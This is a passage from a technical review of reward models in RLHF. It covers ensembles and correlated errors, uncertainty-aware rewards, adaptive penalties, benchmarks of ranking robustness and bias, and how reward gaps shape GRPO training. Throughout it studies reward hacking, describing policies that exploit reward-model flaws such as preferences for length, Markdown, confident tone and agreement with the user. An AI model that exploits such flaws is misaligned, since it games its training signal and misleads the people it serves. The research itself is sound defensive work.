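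Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensemble members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training matter. But reinforcement learning can move the policy far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How much error averaging leaves

The earlier formula for the error variance of an averaged reward shows how much shared errors matter. For n models with error variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the summed errors includes n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

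[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the ensemble's error variance is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 times that of a single model. The standard deviation, or typical size of the error, falls by only 18%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also expresses this as an effective number of independent models, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The table shows both quantities.

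| Correlation between errors | Variance left with 5 models | Variance left with 20 models | Variance left with unlimited models | Independent models that 5 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 34% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 62% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90% | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from five models to twenty removes only another 6% of the original variance, while keeping five models and reducing the correlation to 0.3 removes another 24%.

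The correlations in the formula are between the reward models' errors. The score correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 that fitted the T5 models can't be used in it directly, because two good reward models also give similar scores when both are right.

The formula describes a typical response, but best-of-n looks for the response with the highest score, which often has an unusually large error. If the errors have thin enough tails, Afrin and Shihab show that the chosen response's expected overestimate is at most

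√(2v log n),

where v is the error variance of the ensemble's average and n is now the number of responses. (This leaves out any error that is the same for every response to the prompt, because it can't affect the choice.) With 64 responses and σ = 1, the limit is 2.88 for a single model, 2.38 for five models with a correlation of 0.6, and 1.29 for five independent models. The five correlated models would reach the single model's limit of 2.88 at about 450 responses. An ensemble with shared errors therefore allows more search before the risk of hacking becomes as high, but more search can still use up the benefit.

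Afrin and Shihab measured how correlated the errors were among four reward models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.55. Using all four instead of one reduced the overestimate for the response chosen as the best of 32 from 1.19 to 0.80 with one policy and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The chosen responses improved less, with their average shortfall from the best available response falling from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first policy and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

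The true correlation may be lower than 0.55, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all four. They show that two reference measures with independent errors would solve this problem, but such measures are hard to find. On open-ended prompts, the two reference models they tried had a Spearman correlation of −0.21 with each other.

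Math problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the answers. In a second test, a small policy wrote 32 answers to each of 120 questions, and at least one was correct for about 37% of the questions. The mean of five reward models picked a correct answer for 10% of the questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single model. Any advantage of the minimum or the uncertainty penalty over the mean was small enough to be due to chance. In this test, the ensemble clearly reduced the overestimate of the reward but helped less with finding the right answer.

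### Training on a shared error

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains more and more reward models in the same way, each with a new seed, and averages their rewards. The best policy for that average approaches the best policy for the mean reward over all possible runs. The ensemble prevents reward hacking if this mean equals the true reward. But if every run tends to overrate lists, the policy learns to overuse lists however many models the developer adds.

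Their analysis also shows why a KL penalty and an ensemble work well together. If the reward model overrates a response by N, the error makes that response more likely under the optimal policy, relative to a correctly scored one, by a factor of exp(N/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. An error of 0.5 gives a factor of about 12 when β is 0.2 and about 148 when β is 0.1. An ensemble reduces N by canceling individual errors, and a stronger KL penalty limits the effect of the remaining error. But the penalty also limits how far the policy can move toward responses that really are better.

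### Disagreement as a warning sign

The conservative rules assume that disagreement between reward models signals an error. Gleave and Irving tested this in 2022, before either of the experiments above. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained language model, giving each member a new final layer and a different random half of the preference data. They then used disagreement to choose which pairs of summaries people would label. If disagreement reflects gaps in what the models have learned, labels for those pairs should be especially useful.

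With 4,096 labels, choosing pairs by disagreement among ensemble members was no better than choosing them at random. To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained reward models on labels from another model whose exact preference probabilities they knew, so they could measure every error. The Spearman correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several language models instead. Eisenstein and colleagues' later results with pretraining ensembles supported this idea. But Gleave and Irving did not train any policies, and their task was narrow. Selecting pairs of summaries at random may be hard to beat when most pairs are about equally informative.

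Greater variety among the members can't fully solve the problem, because disagreement doesn't reveal an error they all share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part, with all the parts independent. In the example with five models and a correlation of 0.6, the shared part has variance 0.6σ² and each individual part has variance 0.4σ². The expected variance among the five scores is ⅘ × 0.4σ² = 0.32σ², which doesn't depend on c, so the members could all overrate a response by ten points and still agree closely.

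Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores can find the shared error either. If the true quality of each response were higher by some amount, which can differ between responses, and every model's error on that response were lower by the same amount, the scores would stay the same but the shared error would change. Only outside evidence, such as a human rating or an automated test, can distinguish the two cases.

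The variance among the models in Coste and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean reward, but rose by only about 20% with a variance penalty. The penalty kept the policy away from responses that only some members overrated. This made a large difference in their experiment, where random label noise caused many of the errors, but variance is of little use for detecting responses that every member overrates.

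### Ensembles of different kinds of reward model

Models with different losses, datasets and base models should share fewer errors than models that differ only in their seeds. Many ensembles instead save compute by sharing one base model among their members. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that ensembles of low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

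An ensemble drawn from several model families can still be hacked. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward is the probability a language model assigns to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. Training with a single evaluator led to reward hacking, so the researchers averaged the log-probabilities from Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother during training, but the policy still learned exploits that worked on all four. These evaluators were prompted language models rather than trained reward models, and the Qwen evaluator was the policy itself, so an ensemble of separately trained reward models might do better.

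A weak member can also make a mixed ensemble less accurate than its best member alone. Suppose two models' errors have standard deviations of 1 and k, and a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average is (1 + k² + 2ρk)/4, so averaging helps only if this is below 1, the first model's error variance. With a correlation of 0.6, adding the second model makes the reward less accurate if its errors are more than 1.23 times as large as the first model's. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit rises to 1.46. A developer can therefore accept a somewhat less accurate model if its errors are weakly enough correlated with the first model's.

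The experiments above compare mixed groups with single evaluators, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the mixing. In Afrin and Shihab's four-model study, both two-model groups consisted of DeBERTa models, so they can't separate the effect of mixing different models from the effect of using more of them. The closest evidence is still the gain from 87.3% to 90.0% on TL;DR when the pretraining seeds differed. A direct test would compare a mixed ensemble with a seed-only ensemble of the same size and average accuracy, and train a policy on each. To isolate the effect of the loss, the data or the base model, the test would need ensembles that vary only one of them.

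### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

A single reward model can also estimate its uncertainty, which takes less compute than an ensemble. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a model to predict several quantiles of the rating that a response would receive. The loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90th percentile, for instance, it penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. The researchers use the predicted median as the reward and measure uncertainty by the width of an interval chosen to contain about 90% of held-out ratings.

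The method is for use with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO reinforces a response according to its advantage, which is its distance from the group's average reward in standard deviations. Pan and colleagues replace this with

advantage = [s²/(s² + u²)] × (r − μ)/s,

where r is the response's reward, μ is the group's average, u² is the uncertainty variance for that response, and s² is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average u². A very uncertain response gets a weight near zero.

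In their example, a good short answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the group of four averages 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one 1.66. If the padded answer has an uncertainty variance of 100 and the other three have 1, the new formula cuts the padded answer's advantage to 0.40, but it also lowers the good answer's to −0.22. The weights reduce the unreliable score's effect on the padded answer's own advantage, but that score still raises the group average above the good answer's score.

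The paper's baselines include deep ensembles, which are sets of networks trained from different random starts. In the main test, each method selects the half of the test responses for which its uncertainty estimate is lowest. The table shows the mean squared error of its predicted ratings on that half. The first column is for a model without an uncertainty estimate, tested on a random half.

| Dataset | Random half | Deep ensemble | Pan and colleagues' method |
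|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

The new method had the lowest error on all three datasets, but its lead was large only on the safety data. On the other two, the deep ensemble achieved most of the same improvement.

These results don't show that the method prevents reward hacking. The abstract reports less of it, but the experiments use fixed datasets, and the paper leaves wider tests of policy training to future work. The intervals also depend on held-out ratings of ordinary responses, so they may be too narrow for the unusual responses that a policy learns to produce. If the ratings are biased toward long answers, the intervals can be narrow even when the predicted rewards are wrong.

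### Penalties that change during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) look for hacking in the policy's responses instead of in the reward model's uncertainty. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their rewards and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model then checks every new response against the current list of habits and subtracts 0.5 points from the reward for each match. Habits that no longer match any sampled response drop off the list.

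They tested the method, called Dynalize, on mental health counseling and creative writing. The table gives scores on an external benchmark for each task. "Best" is the highest-scoring checkpoint, and "late" is the average over checkpoints from the last quarter of training.

| Task | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, late | Dynalize, best | Dynalize, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
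| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Dynalize ended with lower rewards but better benchmark scores. The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counseling benchmark, which could have favored Dynalize. But Dynalize's late advantage was almost the same with Kimi K3 as the judge (0.46 points) as with GLM 5.2 (0.45).

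Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by retraining it on the original 30,000 preference pairs plus about 15,000 new ones in which the rejected response showed one of the discovered habits. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy still hacked it, mostly through different habits. This is a reason to keep checking for new habits during training.

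Unlike a disagreement penalty, Dynalize can catch an error that every reward model shares, as long as the language model reading the responses recognizes it. It works only after a pattern has appeared in several responses, and it can miss subtle problems such as a plausible false claim. The paper compares Dynalize with a single reward model but not with an ensemble, so it is unclear which works better or how much using both would help.

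## How is the robustness of a reward model's rankings tested?

Researchers test robustness by altering the prompt or the responses and comparing the reward model's new ranking with the old one or with a known right answer. A robust model's ranking should stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as rewording the request, but should change when the quality of a response does. A known answer is especially useful because researchers can use it to find errors that several reward models share, which they can't detect from the models' scores alone.

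### Harder choices

On the two-response choices in *RewardBench* (2024), the best reward models already score above 95%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

*RewardBench 2* makes the choice harder by giving most prompts one good response and three bad ones, which lowers the expected score for random guessing to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them.

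The table compares two strong results. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the benchmark's own list, averaging 84.1% over all six domains. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to act as a judge, with a written guide for each domain. They left out the Ties domain, so the averages below exclude it too.

| Domain | What is wrong with the bad responses | Skywork | DeepSeek with guide |
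|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual errors | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| Precise instruction following | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 76.1 |
| Math | Wrong answers | 77.6 | 84.7 |
| Safety | They comply when they shouldn't | 96.7 | 96.4 |
| Focus | They answer a slightly different prompt | 98.4 | 92.3 |
| Average of the five | | 84.7 | 86.8 |

Without the guide, DeepSeek averaged 68.3% and scored 68.0% on Safety. Yue and colleagues had a language model write each guide from 100 of the benchmark's cases, then tested on the rest. The large gain on Safety suggests that a judge can score poorly because it applies a different standard from the benchmark's, even if it can tell the responses apart.

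Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original, partly because they must pick the good response out of four instead of two. If the scores of good and bad responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would pick the good response out of four about 78% of the time, and one that orders 95% correctly would do so about 88% of the time. The change in format could therefore account for 7 to 12 of the 20 points.

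A reward model with a high score can usually find a good response among clearly worse ones, which is what best-of-n requires. The score doesn't measure whether the model ranks the three bad responses correctly. The usual DPO recipe also depends on the lowest-ranked response, so it could still produce a poor preference pair when used with a high-scoring model.

### Style and small errors

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model ranks a right response above a subtly wrong one that looks more polished. Each right and wrong response comes in three styles: short, long plain text, and long text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three, the right response has the more elaborate style in three, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in the three that make up the hard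 set.

The average over all nine comparisons can hide a serious weakness. A reward model that always picks the right answer when the styles match, but otherwise always picks the more elaborate one, scores 67% overall and 0% on the hard set.

*RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat random guessing when style favored the wrong response. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) later tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on the hard set of *RM-Bench*. The table shows the range of their accuracy in percent.

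| Hard-set domain | Lowest of eight models | Highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 16.5 | 55.0 |
| Code | 25.2 | 51.9 |
| Math | 30.9 | 69.7 |
| Safety, where the model should refuse | 88.6 | 98.4 |
| Safety, where the model should answer | 44.6 | 86.0 |

Seven of the eight models scored below 33% on Chat, where random guessing would score 50%. They preferred the wrong but more elaborate response at least twice as often as the right one.

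A reward model that does well on the hard set can give more weight to a small error than to length and Markdown. It may still be vulnerable to other features of style, such as a confident tone.

### Reworded prompts

People can ask for the same thing in many ways, and the best response should not depend on the phrasing. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested reward models on this with 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles. For each response, language models wrote a prompt for which it is the best of the four, and two paraphrases of that prompt. In one set about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition calls for a terse, formal response, while a request for a talk to teenagers calls for a casual one.

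This design tests whether a reward model uses the prompt at all. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way for every prompt, so it would pick the right response for one prompt in four and order exactly half of the pairs correctly.

Ranking consistency is the share of cases where all three phrasings rank the four responses identically. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so three random rankings would all match 0.17% of the time. The table gives percentages for Skywork, a standard reward model, and for language models that Zhou and Li prompted to judge the responses.

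| Model and method | Pairs ordered correctly | Right response ranked first | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one at a time | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranking all four at once | 58.23 | 36.84 | 1.64 |

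Skywork and Qwen3-235B were almost equally accurate, but Skywork was far more consistent. According to Zhou and Li, the judges that rank all four at once are unstable because it is hard to choose among 24 orders in a single pass.

Zhou and Li also conclude that good pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee good best-of-n selection. Most of the gap between the two is expected, because best-of-n selection has more responses to choose from. Under the same normal assumption as before, a model that orders 70% of pairs correctly should rank the right response first about 47% of the time, close to Skywork's 49%.

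The consistency measure is strict, because one swap between neighboring responses counts as much as a complete reversal. With a score of 57.95%, Skywork could be ordering anywhere from 72% to 95% of response pairs the same way under two phrasings. A developer who uses only the top response could get better results than the score suggests.

A reward model can also be consistent without being accurate. Zhou and Li used two DPO-trained policies as implicit reward models and found them about as consistent as Skywork, at 55.9% and 58.8%. But the policies ordered only about 55% of pairs correctly, so they barely responded to the preferences in the prompts. A reward model from the same Tulu 3 family as one of the policies ordered 62.7% correctly. *RM-Bench* had found that DPO models did better than standard reward models, so which kind does better seems to depend on the test.

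*reWordBench* (2025) makes a wider range of changes to prompts and responses. It uses 28 transformations, and even minor edits can cause large drops in accuracy, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). *reWordBench* found that all the top *RewardBench* models it tested were brittle under these changes. Adding a regularization term during training made reward models more consistent and led to better outputs when the models were used for alignment.

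Both tests use language models to write paraphrases, and a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, so a change in ranking is not always a mistake. Zhou and Li filtered their paraphrases by similarity and inspected a random fifth of the sets, while *reWordBench* used smaller manual checks.

### Missing or mismatched text

Removing part of a reward model's input can also show what the model relies on. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* with reward models that estimate whether a math solution is correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 4 to 32 solutions to each question in two math benchmarks. The researchers ranked the solutions with a reward model, changed its input, ranked them again, and measured the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

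Removing the question changed the ranking least. Removing the first half of each solution lowered the correlation much more, and replacing the question with a different one also had a clear effect. In a separate test of reward values, changing the numbers in the question had a larger effect than deleting it, especially on grade-school problems.

The correlation also rose with the number of solutions, which Xu and colleagues interpret as greater consistency. Some of that rise comes from the measure itself. If two sets of normally distributed scores have a true correlation of 0.8, their expected Spearman correlation is 0.67 with 4 solutions and 0.77 with 32.

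They then measured how the changes affected best-of-n. The table shows average percent accuracy on four math benchmarks. The Skywork reward model selected from solutions by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two Llama reward models selected from solutions by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The outcome model was trained on final results, and the process model was trained on labels for individual steps.

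| Input to the reward model | Skywork, best of 16 | Llama outcome model, best of 8 | Llama process model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of solution removed | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of solution removed | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

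The reward models kept 71% to 81% of the gain from best-of-n when they were not given the question. When given the wrong question, both Llama reward models did worse than using no reward model.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and consistent with the question, rather than whether its reasoning solves the problem. The results support this only in part. A solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, so a careful human grader could also find many errors without seeing the question. If the numbers in the question change, the old solution is usually wrong, so a good reward model should change its score.

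A reward model passes this kind of test if its ranking changes when the question is removed. Passing shows that the model uses the question, but not that it understands the problem, since it could be checking only whether the same numbers appear in the question and the solution. A more direct test would compare a correct solution with an equally coherent solution to a slightly different problem.

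### Known biases

A bias test changes one feature that should not decide the ranking, such as length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Four were recent models from Skywork and Ai2, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, researchers compared a wrong answer to each grade-school math question with two correct ones, one concise and one verbose. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171, and the verbose correct ones 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer much more often when it was verbose, but several newer models chose it less often. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

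Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without this phrase than with it. A policy trained on such rewards could learn to sound confident even when it is wrong.

**Agreement with the user.** In this test, the user suggests an answer in the prompt. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion. The table shows how often the model chose the user's answer when the prompt included one.

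| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

The last two models share a base model but differ in training, and Ai2's chose the user's wrong answer almost twice as often. The three Skywork models had the same reward training but different base models, and their rates also differed. So both training and the base model seem to affect this bias.

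**Prefixes.** Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added a short statement about identity to the start of a response. They used two measures, where p₁ and p₂ are prefixes:

auto-influence = (share of responses a for which the model prefers p₁ + a to p₂ + a) − ½

cross-influence = (accuracy with p₁ on the better response and p₂ on the worse one) − (accuracy with no prefixes).

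A Llama 2 7B reward model trained on answers from a legal-advice forum preferred a response that began with "I am a woman." to the same response without the prefix 98.8% of the time, giving an auto-influence of 0.488. Adding the prefix only to the worse response lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to 61%, while adding it only to the better response raised accuracy by 9 points.

The 18-point drop is better evidence of a practical effect than the 98.8%, because it shows the prefix often outweighed a real difference in quality. Even a tiny bonus for the prefix decides between two otherwise identical responses, so the 98.8% alone exaggerates the problem.

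The bias came mostly from the training data. Before reward training, different base models favored different prefixes, but after training on the same forum data they favored similar ones. Reward models trained on an Anthropic dataset of machine-written responses tended to prefer responses without a prefix. Training on extra copies of the data with random prefixes greatly reduced the prefixes' effect on accuracy.

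**Model-specific style.** Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher rewards to text that resembles the output of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured the likelihood per byte that the model assigned to each response and subtracted the median for the other nine. They then correlated this difference with the reward over 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts. For each reward model, the absolute correlation averaged about 0.1 across the language models, but some individual values were between 0.2 and 0.4.

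This is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests give. Some models may write better responses, and the correlation pools different prompts, so it could partly reflect differences between them. Comparing versions of the same answer written in different models' styles would separate style from content.

Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these biases without retraining. They took the average difference between the reward model's internal states for, say, verbose and concise answers, and scaled it to a direction p of length one. They then removed that direction from each internal state h before calculating the reward:

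new h = h − (p · h)p.

The method reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and position bias for three of the models. Removing all three biases together lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also affecting agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

If a reward model passes a test for bias on a feature, that feature probably won't decide its rankings in similar cases, but the model may still have other biases. The same feature can raise rewards in one model and lower them in another, as the length test shows, so a developer should check for both.

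### Flawed responses designed to score well

Bias tests usually add a feature that has little to do with quality. RewardHackBench, which Liu and colleagues introduced with *HARVE*, instead pairs a sound response with a flawed one that may look equally good. It has 1,203 pairs in 13 categories.

Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers wrote or revised the questions and sound responses, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each response to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs under the lawyers' supervision. The other 419 pairs come from the Chat-Hard part of *RewardBench*, so they are not independent of that benchmark.

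Eight reward models preferred the sound response in 67.53% to 84.07% of pairs on average. The table also shows their results on responses that appeal to fake or unsupported authority, omit necessary caveats ("hedge stripping"), or answer a related but different prompt.

| Reward model | All pairs | Fake authority | Hedge stripping | Different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5 | 56.6 | 71.4 | 52.2 |
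| InternLM2 1.8B | 70.0 | 89.9 | 74.3 | 52.2 |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 55.1 | 21.4 | 88.9 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 82.8 | 78.3 | 75.7 | 81.4 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 71.0 | 83.8 | 57.1 | 47.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 72.2 | 62.9 | 92.0 |
| FsfairX 8B | 71.8 | 81.3 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 79.9 | 83.8 | 77.1 | 66.8 |

GRM scores only 6 points below InternLM2 20B overall, but their scores on hedge stripping differ by 56 points, so they must order at least 56% of the hedge-stripping pairs differently. A developer choosing between them for legal advice would learn little from the overall scores.

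The last column is close to the test missing from the math study, because these flawed responses can be coherent even though they answer the wrong prompt. Four of the eight models scored close to chance, while three preferred the right response more than 80% of the time. So some reward models tend to ignore the question, but not all do.

Small differences between categories may be due to chance. The hedge-stripping results are consistent with a test set of 70 pairs. On a set that size, random guessing would score between about 38% and 62% in 95% of tests. GRM's 21.4% is clearly below that range, but FsfairX's 40.0% is within it.

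A high score shows that a reward model resists flaws people have already described. But GPT-5-mini wrote the professional flaws without searching, as a policy does during reinforcement learning, for responses that a particular reward model would overrate. In the Dynalize experiment, a reward model retrained on known bad habits still rewarded new ones.

*HARVE* itself is a way to repair the weaknesses that the benchmark finds. For each of a model's three or four worst professional categories, Liu and colleagues collect training pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed response, and average the difference between the internal states for the flawed and sound responses. If w is the final linear layer that turns the internal state into a reward, and P projects onto the space that these average differences span, the new layer is

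new w = w − αPw,

where α sets the strength of the edit. By the paper's table of results, this raised the models' average on the targeted categories from 62.3% to 86.2%, although the text reports a smaller gain of 21.1 points.

The edit also raised the average on the hard set of *RM-Bench* from 56.4% to 61.7%, but the researchers considered *RM-Bench* results when choosing α. Accuracy on the other RewardHackBench categories fell for three of the eight models. Fixing known weaknesses can therefore create new errors, which is a reason to keep some tests out of tuning.

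### Testing whether a change is real

When a reward model does slightly worse after a change to its input, the drop may be chance. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, use a statistical test to find out. For each preference pair, they convert the reward gap into the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins, which they call the model's confidence. They then measure how far confidence falls after a change to the prompt or the responses:

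d = σ(gap before) − σ(gap after).

The effect size is the mean of d divided by its standard deviation. The following example uses six invented pairs with typos added to the prompts.

| Pair | Gap before | Gap after | Confidence before | Confidence after | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
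| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.82 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The mean of d is 0.12 and its standard deviation is 0.10, so the effect size is about 1.2.

If typos made no systematic difference, each d would be as likely to be negative as positive, and all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of the six signs would be equally likely. Only two combinations, the actual signs and all six positive, give a mean at least as high as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

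With more pairs, there are too many combinations to check, so Zang and colleagues try B random ones. If c of them do at least as well as the real data, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). A reward model fails if the p-value is below a threshold, such as 0.05, and the effect size is above a margin that the tester chooses. With a margin of 0.2, the model in the example fails.

Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because only pair 4 changed order. A drop from six correct pairs to five could easily be due to chance, but confidence fell in five of the six pairs.

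Testing many changes raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 0.05 level, a model unaffected by any of the changes still has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of the ten p-values is at most 0.05 × k/10, and counts the k smallest as significant. A p-value of 0.03 would count if at least six of the ten were that low, but not if the other nine were all above 0.05. Zang and colleagues use a version that sets looser thresholds for groups of changes that are more likely to have an effect.

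The test covered 26 reward models, using pairs from *RM-Bench* and ten changes. Five changes added emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typos to the prompt. The other five altered the responses through synonyms, added length, Markdown, translation, or the last three combined. By the paper's count, 21 of the 26 models failed on chat prompts. Synonyms and translation affected the models most, and the effects were generally smaller on math and code than on chat and safety.

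The translation results are hard to interpret. If a user writes in English and both responses are in another language, both may be poor answers, so a smaller gap between their scores could be reasonable.

A large effect size also doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of confidence. If confidence falls by about 0.01 on every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect size is 2 even if no pair changes order. Confidence falls by less than 0.01 when a reward gap shrinks from 9 to 5, but by 0.76 when a gap goes from 2 to −2. For models with large reward gaps, the result therefore depends mainly on the few close pairs. Reporting the share of pairs that changed order would show how much the rankings changed.

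The test detects only falls in confidence, so a reward model can pass even if a change makes it much more confident. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had an effect size of −0.489 for Markdown, meaning its confidence rose. It leads the *RewardBench 2* list but lost confidence significantly under six of the ten changes, while the older tulu-2-dpo-13b passed all ten. A model that gave every response the same score would also pass all ten, so a pass is useful only if the model is also accurate.

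## Does a better test score mean a better-trained policy?

A reward model with a higher benchmark score usually picks better responses in best-of-n, but it doesn't reliably train a better policy with reinforcement learning. Most benchmarks test only whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are and which responses the policy tends to write.

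### Order and gaps

Best-of-n and ordinary DPO pairs use only how the reward model ranks the responses. PPO and GRPO, which are policy-gradient methods, also depend on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, because they change the probability of each sampled response according to how far its reward is above or below a baseline.

GRPO's advantages are rewards standardized within each prompt. As in an ensemble, standardizing removes differences in scale and the arbitrary constant, but not in the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. In the table, models S and T rank four responses identically, and their scores differ only for the best one.

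| Response | Score from S | Score from T | Advantage with S | Advantage with T | Rank-based advantage, S or T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 1.34 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.45 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −0.45 | −0.56 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.34 | −0.88 | −2.00 |

Kendall's tau between S and T is 1, but training on S makes response 2 more likely, while training on T makes it less likely. An error in the order can also do little harm. If S swapped its scores for responses 3 and 4, training would still discourage both, although *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, states that any ranking inversion misleads GRPO.

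The last column shows a method that ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) space the advantages evenly from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst, because they consider a reward model's comparisons more reliable than its score differences. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using eight responses per prompt. Their method reached higher rewards than GRPO, and a language-model judge preferred its responses at most of the matched training steps.

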